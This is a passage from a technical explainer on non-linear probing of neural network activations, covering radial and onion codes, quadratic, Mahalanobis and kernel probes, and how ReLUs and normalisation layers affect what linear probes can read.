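The solver also checked whether the probe had found the plane that the network uses or only one that overlaps with it. For each sentence, the solver computed the gradient of the network's country output, which is the direction in activation space that changes the output fastest. This calculation needs no probe or labels. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in these gradients, so the network's sensitivity to country is almost entirely two-dimensional. The overlap between the gradient plane and the probe's plane was 0.757, on a scale where identical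 planes score 1 and random planes about 0.18, so the probe had found roughly the right plane. Different training runs of the probe produced different planes, and the less accurate ones had an overlap of only about 0.33.

In a last test, the solver moved every sentence to the same average position in the plane and left the other 62 dimensions unchanged. Accuracy on country fell to 50.1%, the same as always giving one answer, while the other seven features lost at most about two percentage points. This weakens the claim that the network reads food and country from one shared axis. Food is easy to predict from the angle in the plane, but if the network could still predict food without the plane, it must have had another copy of food elsewhere. The shared axis certainly describes where the points lie, but it is much less clear whether the network relies on it for food.

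The solver who proposed the XOR reading also searched over rotations of the activation space and found one non-linear coordinate that flips the network's output when replaced. This supports the view that the output depends mostly on one dimension.

### How a ReLU removes the linear copy and the next layer rebuilds it

Country stops being linearly decodable for one layer, the puzzle layer. Linear probes predict it with 99% accuracy just before that layer, 43% at that layer and 96% just after it.

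The loss happens at the ReLU. Before the ReLU, a linear probe can still detect country well, and nearly all of that signal is in 53 of the 64 neurons, whose values are negative for almost every sentence. A linear probe was 98.1% accurate on those 53 neurons and 47.6% accurate on the other 11. Suppose a neuron's value is −1 for sentences with a country and −3 for the rest. A threshold at −2 separates the two groups perfectly, but the ReLU turns both values into zero.

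The bullseye existed before the ReLU. Classifying sentences by distance from the centre was 93.1% accurate before the ReLU and 94.8% accurate after it. The values before the ReLU are weighted sums of the previous layer's values plus constants, and this calculation can rotate or stretch a layout but cannot turn a flat boundary into a round one. The previous layer must therefore have encoded country both linearly and radially, and the ReLU removed only the linear encoding.

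The result of a linear probe can therefore depend on whether it is attached before or after a ReLU. Someone who had probed this layer just before the ReLU would have found all eight features linearly decodable and had no reason to look for one stored as distance from a centre.

The next layer then converts distance back into a direction. The solver examined the 16 neurons that contribute most to the country output and found that nearly all of them work alike. Each one draws a line across the plane, is inactive on the near side, and becomes more active the farther a point lies beyond the line. The lines face outward in different directions, so together they surround the centre. In the simplified layout, four such neurons are enough:

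ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(y − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1)

At (1, 1) every term is zero. At (3, 3) the first and third terms are each 2, for a total of 4, and by symmetry the other clusters also score 0 or 4. A linear probe on the next layer can add up the outputs of these four neurons and put its threshold at 2. The real neurons are spread unevenly around the centre, so the network's boundary is an ellipse rather than a circle.

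### Why accuracy fell below 50%

Two solvers' linear probes scored 44.5% and 43% on held-out sentences, which is worse than guessing. This is unlikely to be bad luck. With 1,500 test sentences, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.3 percentage points, so even 44.5% is more than four standard errors below 50%.

One possible cause is the threshold. When the class means coincide, logistic regression settles on weights close to zero. Small changes to those weights and the threshold barely affect the loss but greatly affect accuracy. If sentences lie at x = −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the middle two are labelled "country", the rule "country if x is above 2" is right only at −3, for an accuracy of 25%. The opposite rule is 75% accurate. The country clusters are close together near the centre, so a small shift of the boundary can put all of them on the wrong side. This explanation predicts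 an AUC close to 0.5 (one solver's was 0.487) together with an accuracy several points away from 50%.

The other possible cause is how the data were split. If two classes have the same mean over the whole dataset, any accidental difference between them in the training set must come with an opposite difference in the test set. With an 80/20 split, a training mean that is too high by 0.01 goes with a test mean that is too low by 0.04. The probe learns the accidental difference and is then systematically wrong on the test sentences. An example in *classification based hypothesis testing* (2016) has twelve points in each class and holds out four from each. The held-out means fall on the wrong sides of the boundary, and the classifier labels only one of the eight held-out points correctly.

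Labels alone can have the same effect. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that holding out one of N examples shifts the share of each class among the rest by 1/(N − 1), always away from the held-out label. It also shows that the problem persists when more than one example is held out. In the most extreme case, a classifier that always predicts the most common training label gets 0% on a balanced dataset when examples are held out one at a time. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) credits this case to Kohavi in 1995.

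XOR data are especially prone to this. If we hold out (1, 1) from the four corners of the square, only (0, 0) has the concept among the remaining three. A line that separates it from the other two misclassifies (1, 1) as lacking the concept. The same happens when any other corner is held out, so the held-out accuracy is 0%. *The Same Analysis Approach* lists such "antilearning" as a separate known cause of results below chance. In *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020), a naive Bayes classifier never exceeded 50% on three XOR-like datasets, whether the data were divided into 4 parts or 256. A small neural network was over 90% accurate with few parts, but fell well below 50% with many.

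The extreme version cannot apply to BlueDot's network, because every cluster contains many sentences and a random split never removes a whole corner. The milder version could apply, but only if the class means are closer together in the solvers' data than random sampling would make them, which might happen if BlueDot had trained the network on the same sentences. Training accuracy would help distinguish the two causes. If it is also below 50%, the threshold is the cause. If it is above 50% while test accuracy is below, the split is the more likely cause. In either case, nobody should reverse the probe's answers and report 55% as a weak linear signal without checking it on new sentences.

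### Would a network do this without being made to?

BlueDot's page does not explain how the encoding came about. One solver suspected that BlueDot had deliberately trained the network to make country hard for a linear probe to read at this layer. The pattern across layers is consistent with that, since it is not obvious why ordinary training would make a network delete a good linear copy and rebuild it one layer later. The puzzle therefore shows that a network can store and use a concept this way, but not how often this happens in networks that weren't designed as puzzles.

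The solvers' attempts at the third task suggest that a radial code does not easily replace a linear one. In one solver's network, distance from the centre of a ring predicted sentiment with 98% accuracy, but a linear probe on the whole layer was still 93% accurate. In an early version of another solver's network, both the distance and a linear probe predicted country with an AUC of 0.9998. Some later versions made country hard to read linearly, but a linear code tended to remain alongside the radial one.

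### Magnitude codes in small recurrent networks

There is better evidence that non-linear codes can arise without anyone designing them. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on a memory task and found that the smallest ones encoded each token's position by magnitude. This code depends on the size of each component in a sum rather than the distance of the whole activation from a centre, so it is not strictly radial, but linear probes fail on it for a related reason.

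They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a fixed-length list of numbers, the state, as their only memory. At each step the new state is

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ uₜ

where uₜ is the new content and the gate zₜ, a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, sets how much of it to write. The task was to read a random sequence of one to nine tokens, drawn from 30 possible tokens, and then repeat it. The networks trained on a million sequences, and had states of between 48 and 1,024 numbers. All of them learned the task, with the smallest reproducing 95% of test sequences exactly and those with at least 128 numbers all of them.

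The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace. They tested this by running the network on two sequences, copying the contents of the supposed subspaces for some positions from one final state to the other, and checking whether the network produced the sequence with those tokens swapped. The swap worked in the largest networks and failed completely in the smallest. A second hypothesis, that the networks stored pairs of neighbouring tokens in linear subspaces, explained the medium-sized networks (97% success with 256 numbers) but not the smallest.

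The way the gates closed was a clue to how each network stored the tokens. In a large network, the gates on individual coordinates closed sharply at different times, so each position had its own coordinates. In a small network, all the gates closed gradually together, so the network stored each token in the same coordinates as the last one, but at a smaller scale. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation*. To read it, the network outputs the token with the largest scale, receives that token as its next input, and subtracts it from the state, which leaves the next token with the largest scale.

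A toy example shows why this is hard for a linear probe. Suppose token a is (1, 0), token b is (0, 1), and the network writes the second token in a sequence at 0.4 times the scale of the first.

| Sequence | State | First token | Second token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, a | (1.4, 0) | a | a |
| a, b | (1, 0.4) | a | b |
| b, a | (0.4, 1) | b | a |
| b, b | (0, 1.4) | b | b |

All four states lie on one line. Going down the table, the first token changes once, so one threshold separates its two values. The second token alternates between a and b, so no threshold gets more than three of the four right. Subtracting the first token, once it is known, leaves (0.4, 0) or (0, 0.4), from which the second token is easy to read. The scale of 0.4 comes from a toy model by Csordás and colleagues, who chose a value below 0.5 so that each token outweighs all later ones combined. The sum 0.4 + 0.16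 + 0.064 and so on never exceeds 0.67.

To test the idea on the trained networks, the researchers replaced one token with another by adding the difference between the two tokens' vectors, scaled according to position. They also trained several probes to recover the sequence from the final state, including an "onion probe" that removes one token at a time.

| Numbers in the state | Linear probe | Small neural probe | Onion probe | Edits by linear subspace | Edits by magnitude |
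| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 1% | 2% | 92% | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 1% | 4% | 97% | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 31% | 55% | 100% | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 89% | 98% | 100% | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

With 64 numbers in the state, edits by magnitude succeeded 87% of the time. When the researchers fixed the terms that let the scale decay with position, the success rate fell to 21%. The last column is less informative for large networks, because edits by magnitude also work there even though those networks have separate linear subspaces for each position. A successful edit therefore does not prove that a network uses an onion code. Csordás and colleagues think the formula is flexible enough to imitate the gating of the larger networks.

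An activation can contain more information than a small neural probe can decode. The probe easily decoded country in BlueDot's network, but here its accuracy was 4% on states from which the network itself could reproduce 97% of sequences. The probe had to predict all the tokens at once, whereas tokens stored in the onion code must be decoded in order.

Networks learn the onion code partly because they lack space. By the researchers' count, a separate direction for every token in every position would require about 300 directions, while the onion code needs only 30 and a set of scales. But lack of space is not enough to produce the code. The researchers also trained networks that had the same 64 numbers to store the sequence in but did not receive their own outputs as input. These networks could not remove one token at a time, and they learned a mostly linear code, which a linear probe read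 with 89% accuracy.

The code also works only for tasks where the network needs items in a fixed order, because the network can't read the fifth token without first removing the four before it. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs, but they suspect that something similar could emerge in transformers, because language models have to fit an enormous number of concepts into a comparatively small residual stream.

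## How do squared terms let a probe read distance from a centre?

BlueDot's network turned distance from a centre back into a direction by adding up the outputs of many outward-facing neurons. A probe can do the same job with one extra input, the squared length of the activation. For x = (x₁, x₂, …), this is ‖x‖² = x₁² + x₂² + …

### One extra feature turns a ball into a half-space

A point x lies within distance r of a centre c if ‖x − c‖² ≤ r². Multiplying out the left side gives

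‖x‖² − 2c·x + ‖c‖² − r² ≤ 0.

For any given ball, ‖c‖² − r² is a constant and 2c·x is a weighted sum of the coordinates. The only term a linear probe can't produce is ‖x‖². If a researcher computes ‖x‖² for every activation and appends it as one more coordinate, the inequality becomes a weighted sum compared with a threshold, so the ball corresponds to a half-space in the enlarged space.

Nobody needs to know the centre beforehand, because it enters only through the weights, and the fit chooses those. Logistic regression also stays convex, since the squaring happens before the fit. If the fitted probe gives ‖x‖² a negative weight v and gives the original coordinates the weights w, the centre is −w/(2v). (A positive v means that the probe answers yes outside the ball.) For example, the score

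−‖x‖² + 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 1

has v = −1 and w = (4, 2), so its centre is (2, 1). The point (3, 1) scores 3 and the point (5, 1) scores −5. In both cases the score is 4 minus the squared distance from (2, 1), so the probe answers yes within distance 2.

With the new feature, the theorem about equal means also no longer applies to the ball-inside-a-shell layout. Both classes have the same average coordinates, but ‖x‖² is ¼ for every point in the ball and 4 for every point in the shell, so the class means now differ and a linear probe can use the difference.

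Activations with two coordinates can be pictured as points on a floor, each raised to a height equal to its squared distance from the origin. The raised points all lie on a bowl. A horizontal plane cuts the bowl in a circle, and the points below the plane are those within a certain distance of the origin. For a ball centred at another point c, the plane has to tilt. At any x, the bowl is exactly ‖x − c‖² higher than the plane that touches it above c. If that plane is lifted by r², the points below it are those within distance r of c. The lifted plane cuts the bowl in an ellipse, which projects onto the floor as a circle.

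This is a standard tool of computational geometry called the "lifting transformation", which turns spheres in D dimensions into hyperplanes in D + 1 (*Tangent Spheres and Integer Distances*, 2026). *Bregman Voronoi Diagrams* (2007) replaces the bowl with the graphs of other convex functions, which gives balls under other measures of how different two points are.

### The full quadratic probe and its shape

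A probe with ‖x‖² as its only extra feature treats all directions alike, so its boundary is always a sphere. The boundary in BlueDot's network was an ellipse, and other concepts need other shapes. The full quadratic probe gives every square and every pairwise product its own weight:

score = xᵀAx + w·x + b

Here A is a symmetric matrix, and xᵀAx is the sum of Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of coordinates. If A has −1 along its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, xᵀAx is −‖x‖².

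Thousands of product weights would be hard to interpret one by one, but every symmetric A has a set of perpendicular directions q₁, q₂, …, its eigenvectors, along which the products vanish:

xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

Each term is the squared position along one direction, an eigenvector, times its eigenvalue λ. The eigenvectors are the axes of the shape, and the eigenvalues determine what kind of shape it is.

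| Eigenvalues | Boundary | Layout it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All negative | Ellipsoid, with "yes" inside | Ball inside a shell |
| All positive | Ellipsoid, with "yes" outside | The shell around a ball |
| Some of each sign | Saddle-like surface (hyperboloid) | XOR |
| One much larger in size than the rest | Roughly two parallel hyperplanes, with a slab between them | Middle stretch of a line |

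The quadratic part of the score 8 − 5x₁² + 6x₁x₂ − 5x₂² has eigenvalues −2 along the diagonal (1, 1) and −8 along the diagonal (1, −1). At a distance t from the origin, the score is 8 − 2t² along the first diagonal and 8 − 8t² along the second, so it reaches zero at t = 2 and t = 1 respectively. The boundary is an ellipse tilted by 45° and twice as long as it is wide. If the eigenvalue of −2 approached zero, the ellipse would stretch without limit and become a slab. Adding a linear term w·x moves the centre without changing the directions of the axes, provided no eigenvalue is zero.

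Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, build the same shapes by combining squared projections. A threshold on one squared projection gives a pair of parallel hyperplanes. Adding two squared projections gives an ellipsoid. Subtracting the second from the first gives a hyperboloid, which detects activations that are large along the first direction but not along the second.

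The sizes of fitted eigenvalues depend on the units of the coordinates, so a huge eigenvalue can belong to a direction in which the activations barely vary, and hardly affect any score. Stretching the space can turn a slab-like ellipsoid into a ball, but it can't change how many eigenvalues are positive and how many are negative. A small eigenvalue may still have the wrong sign by chance. One of the BlueDot solvers got seven negative eigenvalues and one positive, which is strictly a hyperboloid, but the largest eigenvalue was more than three times the size of the next, so "slab" was the better description.

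A probe can also be quadratic when its definition contains no squared terms. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, studied image classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. Their earlier probe fitted a subspace through the origin to each class and assigned an activation to the class whose subspace made the smallest angle with it. They prove that this is equivalent to picking the class with the largest sum of squared projections, which is a quadratic rule. When they replaced each subspace with a single direction, the resulting linear probe often did better, although the quadratic one did much better in the first layers of ResNet-18, the most modern network they tested. A good score from a quadratic probe is therefore evidence of a radial encoding only if a linear probe has failed on the same activations.

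### What the extra terms cost

With d coordinates there are d(d + 1)/2 squares and products, d linear weights and one constant.

| Coordinates | Linear probe | Linear probe plus ‖x‖² | Full quadratic probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 65 | 66 | 2,145 |
| 512 | 513 | 514 | 131,841 |
| 4,096 | 4,097 | 4,098 | 8,394,753 |

The last row shows a typical size for a language model with several billion parameters. A full quadratic probe on one layer would have about 8.4 million weights, and few concepts have anywhere near that many labelled examples.

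Computation becomes a problem even earlier. Lee and Kondor fitted probes for whether a word is singular or plural on small language models from the Pythia family. With 512 coordinates, the linear probe took 38 seconds and the full quadratic probe took 44 minutes, but the quadratic probe was no more accurate (balanced accuracy was 0.919 for the linear probe and 0.917 for the quadratic). With 768 coordinates, the full quadratic probe exceeded their compute limit. Singular versus plural is close to a linear concept, so the extra terms could add little.

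### Distance works best when every dimension carries it

The simplest option, adding ‖x‖² as a single feature, can be extremely accurate or nearly useless. In the earlier example of two Gaussian clouds with the same centre, one with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the other with 2, the best hyperplane is right 58% of the time in any number of dimensions.

The best distance rule puts its threshold where the two clouds are equally dense, at a squared distance of (8/3)·d·ln 2, or about 1.85 times the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, 84% of the narrow cloud lies inside this radius and 63% of the wide cloud lies outside it, which explains the earlier figure of 74%. In 64 dimensions, the squared distance averages 64 for the narrow cloud and 256 for the wide one, with standard deviations of about 11 and 45. The threshold of 118 is far from both averages, so the rule makes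 at most about one mistake in 10,000.

Suppose instead that only two of the 64 dimensions differ between the classes, while the other 62 vary for unrelated reasons and by the same amount in both. The average squared distances then differ by only 6, because the two dimensions contribute 2 in the narrow class and 8 in the wide one. If the other 62 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1, their total contribution fluctuates by about 11 from one activation to the next, which is more than the difference between the classes. If they have a standard deviation of 3, it fluctuates by about 100.

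| Dimensions that carry the radius | The other dimensions | Distance measured in | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | none | those 2 | 74% |
| 64 | none | all 64 | above 99.9% |
| 2 | 62, standard deviation 1 | all 64 | 59% |
| 2 | 62, standard deviation 3 | all 64 | 51% |
| 2 | 62, any standard deviation | the right 2 | 74% |

The last three rows contain the same information and differ only in where the researcher measures the distance. This is partly why activation length was a weak predictor in the puzzle network.

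A full quadratic probe can in principle recover the 74% on its own by giving the 62 irrelevant dimensions no weight. But it has to learn from labelled examples that nearly all of its 2,145 weights should be zero, and with 4,096 coordinates it would have about 4,000 times as many weights. It makes more sense to find the right subspace first and then fit a small quadratic probe inside it, which has only six weights when k = 2.

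### Ways to find the subspace

Principal component analysis is the easiest method to run but the least reliable, because it ranks directions by variance and ignores the labels. In the example above, pooling the two classes gives each of the two informative dimensions a variance of 2.5. These dimensions rank first if the others each have a variance of 1, but last if the others each have a variance of 9. In the second case, keeping only the top components discards the information the probe needs.

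Lee and Kondor found a mild version of this failure in Pythia and a severe one in a simulation. In Pythia, a linear probe on all 1,024 coordinates distinguished singular from plural with a balanced accuracy of 0.929, while a quadratic probe on the top 64 components reached 0.855. In the simulation, they reduced two artificial models to eight dimensions each and transferred probes from one to the other. When they used principal components for the reduction, balanced accuracy fell from 0.996 to 0.573 as they added 56 irrelevant dimensions. When they used the weights of trained probes instead, balanced accuracy stayed at 0.991 for concepts that those probes covered. Keeping more components helps if the irrelevant variation is modest. In the puzzle network, a quadratic probe had an AUC of 0.86 with two components and about 0.99 with twelve.

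The researcher can use the labels to learn a projection. They train a matrix B with k rows, which compresses each activation x to the k numbers Bx, so that the squared length ‖Bx‖² predicts the property. Since ‖Bx‖² = xᵀ(BᵀB)x, this is a quadratic probe with A = BᵀB, restricted to k dimensions and no negative eigenvalues. For activations with 4,096 coordinates and k = 2, B has 8,192 entries, compared with 8.4 million weights for the full quadratic probe.

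Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced this kind of probe for grammar. A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, and a word's depth is its number of links from the root, which is often the main verb. They trained B so that ‖Bx‖² matched each word's depth. For the best layer of BERT-large, the predicted and true orderings of words by depth had a correlation of 0.89, and the word with the smallest predicted depth was the true root in 90% of sentences. For a baseline that passed simpler word vectors through an untrained network, the figures were 0.75 and 64%. These results show that depth can be read as a squared length, but they don't show whether a weighted sum would also work, because Hewitt and Manning compared representations rather than probes.

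They also trained B to make the squared distance ‖B(x − y)‖² match the number of links between any two words. This version needs no separate centre, because each word serves as the centre for the others. Raising k above 64 or 128 brought no gain, although the activations had up to 1,024 coordinates. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies the method to language models with k = 64, after standardising the activations.

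Learned projections have two drawbacks, which the solver of the puzzle network also ran into. Different runs can find different subspaces, because fitting B is not a convex problem, and the learned axes can be skewed. The eigenvectors of BᵀB give undistorted axes. When two classes have the same mean and differ only in spread, useful directions can be found without training by computing each class's covariance and finding where the two differ most. Avitan and colleagues did this to erase concepts.

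Another option is to use directions that linear probes have already found for simpler concepts. Lee and Kondor wanted to detect whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which depends on a product. A quadratic probe on nine features, built from the scores of linear probes for number, had a balanced accuracy of 0.863. A probe on 3,072 features, consisting of the raw activations of both words and their coordinate-by-coordinate products, reached only 0.730. The approach works if the concept combines things that linear probes can read, but it would miss a radial code in a plane that no linearly decodable concept shares.

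The gradient of the model's output shows which subspace the model uses, and computing it requires no labels or probe. If the output depends on a weighted sum w·x, its gradient points along w for every input. If it depends on distance from a centre in a plane, the gradients point towards or away from the centre, so they differ between inputs but all lie in that plane. Counting the dimensions that the gradients span also tests whether the model reads the concept along a single direction. Averaging the gradients first can invalidate this test, because gradients from opposite sides of the centre cancel.

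BlueDot's network was unusually well suited to this method because it had an output for "country". A language model's outputs are next-token probabilities, so someone studying it must first find a prompt for which some token's probability depends on the concept. The method also misses information that the model stores but doesn't use for the chosen output, which a learned projection can find.

All of these methods except principal components start from a known concept. Dooms and colleagues instead trained an autoencoder without labels to reconstruct the squares and products of a language model's activations from a small set of quadratic features. The eigenvectors of each feature's matrix then give a subspace to inspect. In Qwen 3.5, one feature picked out years and another picked out words related to the United States. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) took a similar approach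 and found curved surfaces and separate clusters, but most of the concepts it found looked linear.

### Centring and whitening

Researchers often subtract the average activation m from every activation before they fit a probe. A probe with ‖x‖² and linear terms can express the same functions either way, because ‖x − m‖² = ‖x‖² − 2m·x + ‖m‖², and the probe already has a squared term, linear terms and a constant. The subtraction does affect a probe that uses length alone, because length measures distance from the origin, and subtracting m moves the origin to the average activation.

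Whitening also rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. This generally turns a ball into an ellipsoid, so ‖x‖² may no longer be enough. A full quadratic probe can account for the change by adjusting A. Lee and Kondor confirmed this by rewriting a fitted quadratic probe for 20 random changes of coordinates. Its scores matched the originals to about ten decimal places. A shortcut that kept only 50 of the squares and products failed completely, because changing coordinates can turn a formula with few products into one with many.

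Whitening can help or hurt a plain distance rule, depending on the variance of the irrelevant dimensions. In the example with two informative dimensions out of 64, whitening gives every dimension an overall variance of 1. Accuracy is then about 54% in both noisy cases, up from 51% where the irrelevant dimensions had large variance and down from 59% where they had small variance.

### What normalisation layers do to a radius

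Current language models rescale activations themselves. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the model normalises activations just before each of the transformer's attention and feed-forward blocks. Each block reads the normalised copy and adds its output to the original residual stream.

The Llama models use a version called RMSNorm. It divides an activation x with d coordinates by ‖x‖/√d and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. The division puts every activation on a sphere of radius √d, and unequal gains then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*). The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates first, but this step may matter little in practice. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer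 Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that the coordinates of Llama-3 8B's activations average close to zero even without it.

After the division, x and 3x are the same point. The next block therefore can't read a concept stored in the length of the residual stream vector, even though a probe on the raw stream could read it perfectly. Length can still affect later blocks, because the block adds the same output to x as to 3x. That output turns the shorter vector further, so the two can then point in different directions.

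Distance from a centre in the whole space behaves differently. For a normalised activation y, before the gains,

‖y − c‖² = d + ‖c‖² − 2c·y.

After normalisation, the squared length ‖y‖² is the constant d, so the squared distance from a centre is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. Geometrically, the points on a sphere near a centre form a cap, which a hyperplane can separate from the rest. A linear probe on normalised activations can therefore read distance from any centre, measured over all coordinates, and adding ‖y‖² as a feature would not help. With gains, the same holds for a distance that divides each coordinate by its gain first.

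A radius within a subspace can survive normalisation and remain unreadable to a linear probe, but its normalised value depends on the length of the whole activation. For example, an activation with a radius of 1 in some plane and a remainder of length 10 has the same normalised radius as one with a radius of 2 and a remainder of length 20. If the length of the remainder varies a lot between inputs, a precise radial code in the residual stream becomes less precise in the normalised copy that the next block reads. Anyone who finds a radial code in the raw stream should therefore check whether it is still there after normalisation.

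Normalisation can make a subspace radius linearly decodable. Suppose an activation has a plane, where the radius is 1 or 4, and one further coordinate that always equals 2. Dividing by the total length turns that coordinate into 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 when the radius is 1 and 2/√20 ≈ 0.45 when it is 4. A threshold on this coordinate then separates the two radii. *Explicit Formulae to Interchangeably use Hyperplanes and Hyperballs using Inversive Geometry* (2024) proves the stronger result that a related map, which also appends a constant before sending points to a sphere, turns every ball into a cap of that sphere, wherever the ball is centred. A transformer with a nearly constant coordinate in its residual stream could use normalisation to convert distance from zero in a subspace into a linearly readable direction before any neuron acts on the activation.

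## Which kinds of richer probe are there, and how should one choose?

Probes other than quadratic ones can draw a curved boundary. Some compare an activation with each class's mean and spread, some compare it with individual training examples, and some pass it through a small neural network. The third column of the table gives the number of values each kind has to estimate when activations have 4,096 coordinates.

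| Probe | Boundary it can draw | Values to estimate | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full quadratic | Ellipsoid, saddle or slab | 8,394,753 | Squares and pairwise products are enough |
| One product of two weighted sums | Saddle or slab | 12,292 | The concept depends on a single product |
| Class covariances | Ellipsoid, saddle or slab | 16,789,504 | Each class is a Gaussian cloud |
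| Radial kernel | Any shape | At most one weight per training example, a constant and a width | Nearby activations usually agree |
| Nearest neighbours | Any shape | None, but it keeps every example | The closest examples have the right label |
| Neural network with 100 hidden units | Flat pieces joined together | 409,801 | Little, given enough examples |

### Comparing how the classes spread

Class-covariance methods describe each class by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, and compute both directly from the examples. The squared *Mahalanobis distance* of an activation x from a class is

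M(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

This is distance in units of the class's own spread, so a step in a direction where the class hardly varies counts for more. *Quadratic discriminant analysis* assigns x to the class that makes it more probable. If the two classes are equally common, the score in favour of class 1 is

½ [M₂(x) − M₁(x)] + ½ ln(|Σ₂| / |Σ₁|),

where |Σ|, the determinant, is larger for clouds that fill more volume. In the earlier example of two clouds with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the one-dimensional score for the narrow class is ln 2 − (3/8)x². It reaches zero at x² = (8/3) ln 2, where the two bell curves cross.

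In *WAQS*, Zhu and Khalili (2026) write this score as a quadratic probe whose squares and products have the coefficient matrix −½(Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₂⁻¹), where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the class covariances. If the covariances are equal, this matrix is zero and the probe is linear. For Gaussian classes, a curved boundary therefore helps only if the covariances differ.

Subtracting one class's distance from the other's also removes irrelevant variation. In the earlier 64-dimensional example, two dimensions differed between the classes and the other 62 were noise with a standard deviation of 3. Ordinary distance from the centre classified 51% of points correctly. Mahalanobis distance from the narrow class alone scales down the noisy dimensions but still adds up their fluctuations, and it reached 59%. The difference M₂ − M₁ cancels the noise, because both classes vary equally in those dimensions, and it reached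 74%, the best possible accuracy.

Single-class distances are still common for measuring uncertainty. *ALIEN* (2025) describes a baseline that treats a language model's classification as uncertain when the activation is far from every class mean. A relative version subtracts the activation's distance to the training data as a whole, which has a similar cancelling effect.

The 74% figure depends on knowing the covariances exactly. With fewer examples than coordinates, an estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. Zhu and Khalili address this with shrinkage, which blends each estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix. They write that full shrinkage gives the difference-of-means probe, but this is true only if both classes have the same total variance. Otherwise the squared length ‖x‖² keeps a nonzero weight and the boundary is a sphere, which is the shape needed to separate a ball from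 a shell around it.

The curved boundary made little difference on a real concept. When Zhu and Khalili trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, the linear probe was 92.9% accurate and their quadratic probes ranged from 88.9% to 94.7%.

### Comparing an activation with examples

A nearest-neighbour probe finds the few training activations closest to x and takes a majority vote of their labels. In high dimensions it can fail completely on a ball inside a shell, even though it seems well suited to that shape. When the two clouds from the earlier example are in 1,000 dimensions, two narrow-cloud points are typically about 45 apart, a narrow and a wide point about 71, and two wide points about 89. The nearest neighbours of a wide point are therefore almost always narrow points, so the probe labels everything "narrow" and is right 50% of the time. Distance from the centre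 separates the same data almost perfectly, so a failed nearest-neighbour probe is not evidence against a radial encoding.

Kernel probes also compare x with examples, but they learn how much weight to give each one. The most common kernel is the radial basis function (RBF),

κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 when x and y coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how fast it falls. The probe's score is b + α₁κ(x, x₁) + α₂κ(x, x₂) + …, with one term per training example. Researchers often fit it as a *support vector classifier*, which sets the weights of many examples to zero.

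For example, suppose the concept occupies the middle of a line, with examples at −½ and ½, and the other class has examples at −2 and 2. The concept's examples have weight 1 and the others −1, with σ = 1 and b = 0. The score is 1.49 at 0 and −0.63 at 2, and it crosses zero near −1.4 and 1.4. With a very small σ, the probe behaves like a nearest-neighbour probe. With a very large σ, a support vector classifier's boundary becomes almost flat. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a suitable σ works well because narrow points are more similar to the narrow examples than wide points are, so b can be chosen to put the threshold between the two groups' scores.

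### Concepts that form scattered clusters

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) proposed kernel probes for concepts whose examples form several separate clusters. Its example is the concept "stripes" in a network that classifies tigers, zebras, lions and cows. The network's last layer needs flat boundaries between the four animals, but the task doesn't require a flat boundary between the striped animals and the others. If the clusters sit at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras, the layout is XOR and no flat boundary can separate the striped animals from the others.

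The example works only because the four clusters lie in one plane. If four tight clusters do not lie in one plane, a flat boundary can separate any subset of them from the rest, and activations usually have far more than two dimensions. Scattered clusters should therefore be harder for a linear probe to separate when there are many clusters relative to the number of dimensions.

Crabbé and van der Schaar assume *concept smoothness* instead of linear separability. Under this assumption, examples whose activations are close together in a densely populated part of the space should either all have the concept or all lack it. They tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, with 120 concepts in total. For each concept, they fitted an RBF support vector classifier and a linear probe to 200 examples with the concept and 200 without. The RBF classifier was substantially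 more accurate on new examples. The gap was larger in later layers, which they attribute to those layers having fewer dimensions.

They also measured what share of each class's examples fell inside the concept's region. This share correlated with the true share at 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. The corresponding linear-probe score correlated at 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. That comparison is less convincing because the linear score instead measures how often moving an activation along the concept's direction would raise the probability of the class. A network can represent a concept without relying on it for a particular class.

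In the medical example, a network predicted deaths from prostate cancer, and probes were trained to detect the five grades that doctors use to judge how likely the cancer is to spread. These probes used a linear kernel and were between 90% and 100% accurate.

### Reading a syntax tree from distances

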